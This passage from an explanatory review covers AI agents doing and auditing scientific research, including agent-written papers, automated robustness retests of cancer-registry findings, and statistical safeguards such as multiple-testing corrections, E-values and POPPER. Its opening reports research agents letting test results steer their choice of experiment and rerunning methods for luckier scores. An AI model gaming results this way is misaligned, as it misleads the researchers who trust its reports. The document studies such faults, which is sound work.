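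| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let test results affect their choice of experiment. When the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose it almost half the time. This is the clearest of the four faults. The August agents sometimes committed a version of it by rerunning a method to get a luckier score.

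Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the faults as an auditor. Half of the projects it examined contained the fault in question. It was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

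Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, about 22% of the projects it flagged would have it. The improvement is a good reason to ask for logs, which some proposed disclosure rules would require, but this auditor flags too many sound projects for its verdict alone to justify rejecting a paper.

### Two rejected papers

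In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that, unlike the Anthropic agents' task, had no metric to improve. They took the main questions from two unpublished conference submissions, so the agents could not look up the answers, and asked the original authors to review what the agents wrote. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing time for experiments.

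The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The first question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by changing its internal weights along separate traits. The reviewer named several faults:

- The agent had picked five traits, such as formal and cheerful, without a principled reason. When it extended the work to ten traits, the results no longer held.
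- It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words. A model could pick up the vocabulary and score well without changing in any deeper way.
- Its training datasets were small, and it gave little justification for their size or content.
- It had no comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, so some of the measured effect could have come from training in general.

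The second agent had to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm was meant to go off when changes in the data made the predictions less accurate, but not when the changes were harmless. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model and found that none worked better than existing methods. It then concluded that no internal signal could, which the reviewer called "proof by example".

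The agent then proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful change higher than a harmless one, was 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the alarm lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing on real changes. The reviewer also objected that the agent had written its own version of a rival method even though the original code was public, which makes the comparison less trustworthy.

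AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both left more than half of their model budget unused. But they did disclose bad results. When the first agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, the result overturned its main claim, and the agent reported it.

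Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did use a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings. Its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution.

Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail at this kind of work. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These possible biases cast less doubt on the specific faults, because the failure on ten traits and the fall from 0.76 to 0.60 came from the agents' own experiments.

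## Published findings retested by AI agents

Agents can also retest findings published years ago. Liu and colleagues tried this on 20 papers that used the Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results (SEER) database, a US cancer registry that the National Cancer Institute has run since 1973. About 25,000 publications have used SEER for their main analysis. Most of the findings that an agent could reproduce also held when agents then changed the analysis.

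### Reproducing 20 cancer papers

Liu and colleagues selected the ten most cited papers that qualified and ten more recent ones. A language model split each paper's findings into atomic claims, each a single number or statement that an agent could check separately. For example, the mean and median age at diagnosis are two claims. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol read each paper and the SEER manuals, then wrote its own code to analyse the registry data. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's result was within 5% of the published value.

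The agent reproduced 1,694 of 2,190 claims, or 77.4%, and came within 10% on another 3.5%. Its success ranged from 53% for a paper on cervical cancer to 99.5% for one on bone sarcoma. Of the 420 failures, Liu and colleagues attribute 251 to data problems (mostly missing data), 48 to the agent's own mistakes, and 47 to papers that did not fully specify the analysis.

The success rate may be slightly too high. The agent had the published value while it worked so that it could report whether its own result matched. Its instructions forbade adjusting the method to reach that value, but the model that graded the work received only the agent's final report and couldn't check how many methods the agent had tried.

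### The Perturbation Agent

The agent had reproduced every claim in 579 of the 901 findings, and only these went on to the robustness test. Liu and colleagues built a pipeline of language models and coding agents, the Perturbation Agent, that works in five steps:

1. Select choices. A model lists the analytic choices behind a paper's findings, such as which patients to include. It also reads reports by two agents that analysed the same question without being given the paper, which can reveal choices the paper takes for granted. It keeps at most 20 choices, ranked by importance and feasibility, before any alternative runs.
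2. Propose alternatives. A model suggests one defensible alternative for each choice, or two if they differ materially. A separate model reviews whether each is scientifically justified. The pipeline also fixes in advance what result would count as a change.
3. Rerun. A coding agent first runs the original analysis unchanged and checks the result. It then copies the code, alters only the one choice and the calculations that depend on it, and saves a record of every altered line.
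4. Classify. Another model decides whether the new result changes a finding, merely qualifies it or leaves it stable. If the analysis fails or lacks data, the outcome is "inconclusive" or "unavailable", never "stable".
5. Score. A model rates each direct change from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 mean that the numbers moved but their meaning didn't, and 4 to 6 mean a caveat or a change to a secondary finding. At 7, a main conclusion needs major qualification. At 8 it has lost its support, and at 9 it has reversed.

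The scoring instructions say that a p-value crossing 0.05 is not a reversal by itself.

### A reversal that did not hold up

The bone sarcoma paper found that patients' risk of dying from the cancer, after adjustment for other factors, was not significantly lower in the 2000s or 2010s than in the 1990s. Its patients came from SEER's "Bones and Joints" category. The Perturbation Agent instead selected patients by the codes for where a tumour began, C40.0 to C41.9.

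The second definition added 3,974 records, although the two definitions sound equivalent. With those records included, both decades showed a significant improvement. The change scored 9.

A coauthor of Liu et al. who has medical expertise and knows the SEER data then examined the case. The extra records had changed the disease population, and the database and its manuals suggested that the alternative was less defensible than the original choice. A site code records only where a tumour began, so selecting by site alone can include cancers that aren't sarcomas, such as lymphomas that start in bone. Better treatment for those cancers could raise survival in the enlarged group even if nothing changed for bone sarcoma.

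The 9 looks too high in any case. A significant improvement in a larger sample doesn't necessarily contradict a non-significant one in a smaller sample.

### 55 flagged findings

Liu and colleagues ran the Perturbation Agent with four models. They also asked two coding agents to look for consequential choices without the five-step structure. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the results from all six analysts and linked those scoring 7 or more to the findings they affected.

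| Method | Model | Findings flagged (of 579) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation Agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 |
| Perturbation Agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 |
| Perturbation Agent | Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Perturbation Agent | GLM 5.3 | 5 |
| Direct analysis in Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 |
| Direct analysis in Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 |

Fifty-five findings (9.5%) were flagged by at least one of the six analysts, and 14 (2.4%) by at least two. Each analyst alone flagged between 0.9% and 4.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged five times as many findings when it worked directly as it did inside the Perturbation Agent, while Opus 4.8 flagged about the same number either way.

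Only one analyst flagged each of the other 41 findings. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts complement one another, but scattered false alarms would produce the same pattern. The flags weren't entirely random, though. If the six analysts had flagged findings at random, only about four would have received two or more flags. The analysts may have noticed the same real weaknesses, or several may have chosen the same unsound alternative. One result can also lead an analyst to flag several related findings, which increases the overlap.

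### What ten reviews can and cannot establish

The same coauthor reviewed ten cases that had scored 7 or more, five from the Perturbation Agent and five from the direct analyses. In nine of them, no defensible alternative led to a consequential change.

Two of these nine false alarms, including the bone sarcoma case, came from alternatives that were probably less defensible than the original choice. The other seven had exaggerated scores for changes that only slightly qualified the conclusion. For example, a paper on a rare breast cancer treated non-significant results as showing that patients had no extra risk of other cancers. Codex correctly objected that the data still allowed some extra risk, and the objection scored 8. But the paper already included caveats, so its conclusion hardly changed.

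The tenth case needs further review. A paper on melanoma of the head and neck had attributed rising incidence mainly to the nasal cavity, based on separate significance tests for nasal and other tumours. Claude Code compared the two trends directly and found that both were rising, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.46).

An invented example shows why separate tests can mislead. Suppose nasal cases rise by 3% a year with a standard error of 1 point, and other cases rise by 1.5% with a standard error of 1.2. Only the first trend is significant. But the difference between them is 1.5 points, with a standard error of

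√(1² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.56,

so the data don't show that the trends differ. They don't show that the trends are equal either. In the real case, the data were noisy and the model may have fitted badly, and the reviewer recommended consulting a statistician.

Even if all ten cases were false alarms, as many as 26% of the 54 high-scoring results, or about 14, could be real problems. At that rate, a random sample of ten would contain no real problems about 5% of the time (0.74^10). If the melanoma case turns out to be real, the upper limit rises to about 39%. These figures assume a random sample, and Liu and colleagues do not describe the ten as one. They also relied on a single reviewer from their own team.

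The review also could not measure missed problems, because it covered only flagged cases. The share of brittle findings could therefore be lower or higher than 9.5%.

### Why these findings moved less

In the election survey and immigration studies, AI analysts got both positive and negative estimates from the same data. The cancer findings were steadier. Of the 40 reports by the two agents that had not been given the papers, 39 were comparable with the published work, and a model judged that none of the 39 contradicted the central published conclusion. But some agents may have remembered the papers, one of which has more than 1,600 citations.

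The quantities in the cancer papers are often simpler. The number of new thyroid cancers per 100,000 people has fewer possible meanings than "support for the welfare state". SEER also has written rules for classifying tumours, and standard methods exist for adjusting rates for age, so analysts have fewer decisions to make. The main file holds about 5 million cases, so estimates for common cancers are precise enough that a modest change seldom affects their significance. Estimates for rare cancers, such as the melanoma in the tenth case, lack that precision.

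The test was also narrower. The Perturbation Agent changes one choice at a time, but two changes together can overturn a result that survives each one separately. If an estimate is 10 and each of two alternatives lowers it by 6, either one leaves it at 4, while both together make it −2. Liu and colleagues also counted only major changes to a main conclusion, whereas the social science studies reported any change in sign or significance.

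The test excluded the 322 findings that the agent could not fully reproduce. Many of these failures were due to missing data, which has little to do with brittleness. But a finding that depends on an unstated choice is harder to reproduce and more likely to change when an analyst chooses differently, so the test may have left out some of the most brittle findings. Liu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

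### Twelve sizes for one group of stars

In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a result that probably would not have qualified for the cancer study's robustness test. Their agents tried to reproduce a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues on stars with few heavy elements near the centre of the Milky Way. The 2022 paper reported that these stars spread about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years) from the centre.

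Every run confirmed that these stars concentrate towards the centre, but the agents could not match the paper's numbers, including the sample size. The stated selection rules gave nearly 30,000 stars, compared with 18,000 to 20,000 in the published analysis.

Wang and colleagues then identified three choices that the paper had not fully settled: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a known offset in the distance measurements. Together these give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 variants. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one variant gave about 2.70.

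The correction matters because of how astronomers measure distance. A star's parallax is the slight shift in its apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun. Its distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds. Parallaxes from the Gaia space telescope tend to be slightly too small, and Rix and colleagues gave a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.125, the distance is

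1 / 0.125 = 8.0 kiloparsecs without the correction, and

1 / (0.125 + 0.02) ≈ 6.9 kiloparsecs with it.

A shift of 1.1 kiloparsecs is large for a group whose reported size is 2.7 kiloparsecs. The agents had read the correction in the paper but did not connect it with the later calculation until they saw from the 12 results how much it mattered.

The range probably overstates how brittle the published size is. Half of the variants leave out a correction for a known bias, and an astronomer might reject those six for the same reason the reviewer rejected the bone sarcoma alternative.

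The one match is also weak evidence that the agents had recovered the original method. Twelve results spread over 1.37 kiloparsecs are about 0.12 apart on average, so many other values in that range would also have been close to one of them. Wang and colleagues warn that matching a published number doesn't validate the reasoning behind it. They say they fixed the 12 variants in advance and never aimed for 2.7, although they knew that figure from their first attempt.

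In a separate audit of 13 astronomy papers in *Nature*, Wang and colleagues found that 11 left open at least one choice that an agent needed to make to reach the published result. One paper appeared to give three different numbers of simulations for the same test: 330, 1,000 and 200. The count of 11 is uncertain because some apparent gaps may come from software misreading the papers' text. The preprint also leaves the names of the models and the number of runs blank.

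### Teams with and without ChatGPT

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared agents with people doing the same work, which neither of the studies above did. However, the trial took place in 2024 with the much weaker GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The organisers assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for errors in its code or data, and propose and run two new robustness checks. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely. Members of AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

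| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

Reproduction was easier here than in the cancer study because teams had the original code, which the organisers had already run with small fixes. Even so, only 13 of the 35 AI-led teams succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol, writing its own code, later reproduced 77.4% of the cancer claims. That suggests considerable progress, but the two success rates come from different tasks.

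AI-assisted teams did about as well as human-only teams on robustness checks, which counted as good if they were clear, feasible, new and relevant to the paper's method. But AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the claim under test. After adjustment for differences between teams, the gap was statistically significant, at about one major error per team.

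AI-led teams did not report significantly more false errors than human-only teams, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large increase. The difference could be anywhere from 0.7 fewer to 1.2 more false errors per team, compared with an average of 0.7 across all teams. Missed errors were the bigger problem for every kind of team. The average team missed 85% of the known errors, and AI-led teams missed the most.

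The trial used only 12 papers, and the organisers trusted AI-led teams not to look at the files. Participants became coauthors regardless of how well they did, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some may have tried less hard when they could leave responsibility to ChatGPT. The 37% figure no longer reflects what AI can do. If AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors because people checked less carefully, that problem may be harder to fix with a better model.

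## Checks before an automated finding is accepted

In an invented example, an agent scans 200 dietary variables in a survey that followed 10,000 adults for ten years. For each food, it compares the half who ate the most with the half who ate the least. It reports that instant noodles raise the risk of heart disease by 30%. Of the 5,000 heavy noodle eaters, 390 (7.8%) developed the disease, compared with 300 (6.0%) of the other 5,000. The risk ratio is 7.8 / 6.0 = 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.12 to 1.50 and a p-value of 0.0004.

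The Perturbation Agent, the m-value and the data-dropping test could show whether the link between eating noodles and heart health depends on one analytic choice or on a few people. But even if the result passes these checks, it could still be a chance finding picked out of 200 tests, or noodle eaters could differ from other people in some other way that affects their hearts.

### Correcting for 200 tests

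Suppose an AI agent tests 200 foods for a link to heart disease at the 5% significance level. If no food affects the disease, the agent will find 10 false positives on average. Ioannidis (2005) argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that a finding is less likely to be true when researchers test more relationships and do less to preselect them. If ten of the foods do affect the disease and each test has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, the agent will find on average five true effects and 9.5 false ones, so only about a third of its significant results will be real.

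The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. It keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, regardless of how the foods are related. The noodle result does not meet this threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted:

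1. Sort the 200 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position k a threshold of (k / 200) × 0.05.
3. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept that result and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose these are the five smallest p-values, and no later one meets its threshold:

| Position | p-value | Threshold | Meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
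| 1 (noodles) | 0.0004 | 0.00025 | No |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00050 | No |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.00075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00125 | No |

The procedure accepts the first four results. The result for noodles passes even though it missed its own threshold, because four p-values this small would rarely occur together by chance.

This guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, allows for any relationship between them by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200, or about 5.9. Noodles then fail. The analyst therefore has to choose the correction before seeing the p-values. None of the three corrections needs extra data or much computing, but they can't account for unrecorded tests, and they don't address bias.

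### 28 papers on depression

Unrecorded tests are a serious problem in published research. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined papers based on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US survey whose data researchers can download straight into their analysis software. It found 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. An average of four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the study did not establish which papers AI had helped to produce.

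Depression was the condition studied most often, with 28 papers each reporting a significant association with it. None of the papers corrected for multiple tests. When Suchak and colleagues treated them as 28 tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, 13 associations remained significant. Those with vitamin D and the Mediterranean diet were among the associations that were no longer significant.

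Benjamini–Hochberg would have kept all 28 results. Its threshold for the largest p-value is 0.05, and every published p-value was below that, so it can't remove anything from a list of only significant results. If the 28 papers had come from 200 tests, with the other 172 non-significant and unpublished, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to all 200 would also have kept 13. Suchak and colleagues used 28 as the number of tests because they could not determine the true number of possible tests. The latest survey has more than 700 variables.

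The 13 surviving factors aren't necessarily causes of depression. NHANES measures people at one point in time, so the link with poor dental health, for example, could arise because depressed people look after their teeth less.

Many researchers also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten left out years that were available. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data on both were available for 1999–2020. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* later found 198 papers in 2024 that shared a factor and outcome with another NHANES paper, up from 12 in 2022, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

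Researchers were running multiple tests without correcting for them before they had AI tools. *Results of Observational Studies* counted more than 2,000 associations in the abstracts of papers from the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running US project, and none of the abstracts reported a correction for multiple tests.

### Splitting the sample

New data would be the best test of the noodle claim, but splitting the survey is an easier substitute. Before the run, a researcher puts the responses of 5,000 randomly chosen people in a locked file. The agent searches the other 5,000 responses without restriction and names one food. A script then runs a single fixed test on the locked half. If the agent has found a pattern that is due to chance, that test has only a 5% probability of being significant.

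This check reduces statistical power. A test on 5,000 people will detect a true risk ratio of 1.3 about 71% of the time, but a true ratio of 1.15 only about 25% of the time.

Splitting the data can't expose a problem that both halves share, such as a badly worded question or a difference in smoking. The locked half can also be used only once, because if the agent gets the result and then tries another food, that half becomes part of the search. Bertran and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that repeated use of a dataset can produce overfitting even when no single step looks wrong. If the survey is public, the model may already have been trained on papers that used all 10,000 people, including the locked half.

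### Rerunning the agent on shuffled outcomes

Shuffling lets the agent use the whole sample. A script randomly reassigns the heart disease results among the 10,000 people, which breaks any link between diet and disease but leaves the correlations between foods unchanged. The agent then repeats the entire analysis from the raw data with the same prompt.

Suppose the smallest p-value is 0.0004 or lower in three of 99 shuffled runs. Counting the real run, that makes four in 100, so the corrected p-value is 0.04. Bonferroni would give 0.0004 × 200 = 0.08. The shuffled figure can be lower because people who eat one kind of convenience food tend to eat others, so the 200 variables are equivalent to fewer than 200 separate tests. Shuffling also accounts for choices that Bonferroni doesn't count, such as changing the definition of a heavy eater after looking at the results. The agent can make such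 choices again on the shuffled data.

The shuffle has to come before any processing that uses the outcome. In the cancer study, shuffling the labels after normalization would have missed a leak. Shuffling also can't detect confounding, because it breaks heart disease's link to smoking as well as its link to noodles. The main cost is 99 more agent runs, or about $166 at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues reported.

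### An outcome that noodles cannot affect

Confounding occurs when a third factor, such as smoking, is related to both the suspected cause and the outcome. A negative control outcome can reveal it. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a valid one must not be affected by the suspected cause but must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest.

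Accidental injury could serve as a negative control outcome here. Noodles shouldn't cause accidents, but poverty and heavy drinking could raise the risk of both accidents and heart disease. Suppose 250 of the heavy noodle eaters and 200 of the others had a serious accident, giving a risk ratio of 1.25 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.50). The two groups probably differ in ways unrelated to noodles, and those differences could explain much of the 30% increase in heart disease. But the analyst can't simply subtract one figure from the other, because the bias may differ in size and even direction between the two outcomes (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023, *Negative controls*).

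*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes how researchers have used this method to study flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people were less likely to go to hospital during the flu season, but the difference was almost the same before the season began. Protection against flu can't explain the earlier difference, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

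A control that shows no association is weaker evidence. It may have too few cases, two biases may cancel out, or it may not share the bias that matters. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias.

A control that shows an association can also be hard to interpret. *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* used accidental death as a control and estimated its rate to be 1.78 times as high in cancer survivors as in people without cancer. The paper treats this as a sign of confounding from frailty or closer medical attention. But there were only 199 accidental deaths, and the confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 3.54, so there may have been no difference.

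Negative controls need little computing, but the survey must contain a suitable outcome with enough cases. Someone who knows the subject should choose that outcome in advance, because an agent that could try 50 controls would easily find one that showed no association.

### The E-value

If the survey did not record smoking, the analyst can still calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a confounder is related to noodle eating by a risk ratio of a and to heart disease by a risk ratio of b. Ding and VanderWeele showed in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) how much such a confounder can inflate the observed risk ratio. The maximum factor is

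ab / (a + b − 1).

Setting a and b to the same value, and the factor to the observed risk ratio (RR), gives the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For noodles, with a risk ratio of 1.3, the E-value is 1.3 + √(1.3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.92, as in a worked example in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018). A confounder can't explain the whole result if its risk ratios with the exposure and the outcome are both below 1.92.

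A stronger confounder could explain the result, but it may not. Suppose smoking doubles the risk of heart disease and is twice as common among heavy noodle eaters. Smoking could then inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most 4/3, or 1.33, which is enough to explain the result. But it reaches that maximum only if all the heavy eaters smoke and half of the others do. If the shares are 40% and 20%, the factor is 1.4 / 1.2, or 1.17, which leaves a risk ratio of about 1.11 after accounting for smoking.

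There is no E-value above which a finding is safe. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) explain that how reassuring an E-value is depends on what the analysis has already adjusted for. An E-value of 1.92 is more reassuring if the agent adjusted for age, smoking and income than if it adjusted for nothing. They also recommend reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. For noodles, that limit is 1.12, which has an E-value of about 1.5. In a sample of 87 articles, 33 gave only the E-value for the main estimate.

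The E-value formula requires a risk ratio, but most of the NHANES papers reported odds ratios, which exaggerate the risk ratio when a condition is common. For conditions that affect at least 15% of people, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first. With this correction, an odds ratio of 1.3 has an E-value of 1.54.

The calculation takes seconds and needs no new data, but it covers only confounding. Measurement error could explain the same result even if it were much weaker than the confounding required. According to *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018), the error only has to be as large as the observed ratio. If doctors were 1.3 times as likely to record heart disease in noodle eaters as in other people, that error could produce the whole association.

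### Preregistering an agent's run

A person can preregister an analysis plan, but an agent often writes its plan during the run. The researcher therefore has to fix the conditions of the run beforehand:

- Model: the exact version, its settings and the tools it can use.
- Prompt: the full text, including any background or stated belief.
- Data access: which 5,000 people the agent can analyse, whether it can search the web, and when the locked half will open.
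- Estimand: for example, the ratio of ten-year heart disease risk between heavy and light eaters of the chosen food, adjusted for age, sex, smoking and income.
- Runs: how many there will be and how to combine their results.

Readers can then compare the report with the registration and see whether the researcher changed the prompt or left out a run. Within a run, the agent can still try many models and report the most striking result, unless it also has to commit to a plan before seeing any estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents committed to a plan first, and a stated belief barely moved their average estimates.

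Registration doesn't stop a researcher from testing prompts privately on public data, though this is harder if the analysis has to wait for a model that doesn't exist yet. Registration also doesn't improve a poor plan. It needs no extra data, but the researcher must either give up some freedom to follow unexpected leads or label the results as exploratory.

### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, automate more of the process. Their system, POPPER, starts with a hypothesis in plain language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", an immune signalling protein. It then goes through up to five rounds of testing:

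1. A design agent works out something that should be true if the hypothesis is wrong, such as that ZAP70's activity is unrelated to that of genes linked to interleukin-2. It sees column names and earlier p-values but not the data.
2. Another model checks that the statement really follows, and discards it if the link is weak.
3. A second agent writes code to test the statement and returns a p-value.
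4. Software turns the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence unrelated to the E-value for confounding, and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds.

In the ZAP70 example, the e-values match the formula 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 1 gives 0.5, which weakens the case, while a p-value of 0.0088 gives 5.3. If there is no relationship and each p-value is valid given the earlier rounds, the running product of the e-values averages at most 1, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. POPPER accepts a hypothesis at that level when the permitted error rate is 10%, and it can stop at any round without raising that chance. The product for ZAP70 was 0.5 after one round, 2.67 after two and 30.78 after four, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. The third test produced no result and, judging by the final product, POPPER counted it as a p-value of 1.

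Huang and colleagues measured false positives on data with shuffled columns. They measured power on hypotheses from published research and on genes that laboratory screens had linked to two immune proteins.

| | Published research | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives, without step 2 | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| False positives, p-values combined by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
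| Power, POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

POPPER kept false positives at about the intended 10%, but missed around four in ten true hypotheses. On the interleukin-2 task, it worked nearly ten times as fast as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians. Its results did not differ significantly from theirs, but nine people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The error rate also depended heavily on the model. Most of the tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives on the interleukin-2 task rose to 78%. The most common causes of the failures the team analysed were misinterpreted p-values (36%) and ineffective tests (28%).

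Shuffled columns contain no confounding, so these error rates cover only chance errors. If smoking explained the noodle result, the association would still be in the data, and POPPER could accept the claim. Its agents often added negative controls, but the rule for accepting a hypothesis doesn't require them. POPPER tries to refute the claim that there is no relationship, rather than the hypothesis itself, so each successful refutation counts in favour of the hypothesis.

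### Prompts, logs and failed runs

If an agent runs 200 tests with each of five definitions of heart disease, the Bonferroni correction has to cover all 1,000 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.00005. Reviewers can only tell how many tests the agent ran from a record of the whole search, including failed runs.

Bertran and colleagues propose that researchers disclose prompts on the same terms as code and data, and report results from many specifications. Luo and colleagues want journals to require and audit code and logs of the entire process for AI-generated research. Authors could still delete a run before submitting the logs. Suchak and colleagues suggest that data providers issue access keys and require papers to cite an auditable account number. This would create a record outside the author's control, showing who had downloaded the data but not necessarily how many tests they ran.

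Comerford (2025) writes in *We risk a deluge of AI-written ‘science’ pushing corporate interests* that some journals already require authors to disclose how they used AI and to cite similar analyses of the same data. He warns that reviewers need time to check registrations, data and code, and argues that journals should reward them for the quality of their reviews.

Software could do some of this checking. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent whose work has to pass coded checks for data leakage, multiple comparisons and hypotheses invented after the results were known. The agent completed a paper for each of its 36 test datasets. But the main evaluation measures the quality of the papers and the benefit of working from raw data, not how many false findings the checks prevent.

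### True effects that fail the checks

Requiring every finding to pass every check would also discard many true ones. Suppose a food has a real effect that a single test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. With the Bonferroni threshold for 200 foods, that chance falls to about 20%. Analysts can also use a large set of negative controls to widen confidence intervals and raise p-values, but Bots and colleagues note that this makes a study more likely to miss a real effect.

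A larger sample or a narrower question reduces these losses. If the agent tested only five foods that researchers already had reason to suspect, the threshold would be 0.01 and the chance of detecting the effect would be about 59%. A result that misses the stricter threshold can still be worth testing in new data, provided the paper reports the number of tests and doesn't present the result as established.

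A minimum E-value would exclude weak effects no matter how much data supported them. A true risk ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of 1.43 whether the survey covers 10,000 people or ten million. A journal that required an E-value of at least 2 would reject every risk ratio between 1 and 1.33, including the true ones.
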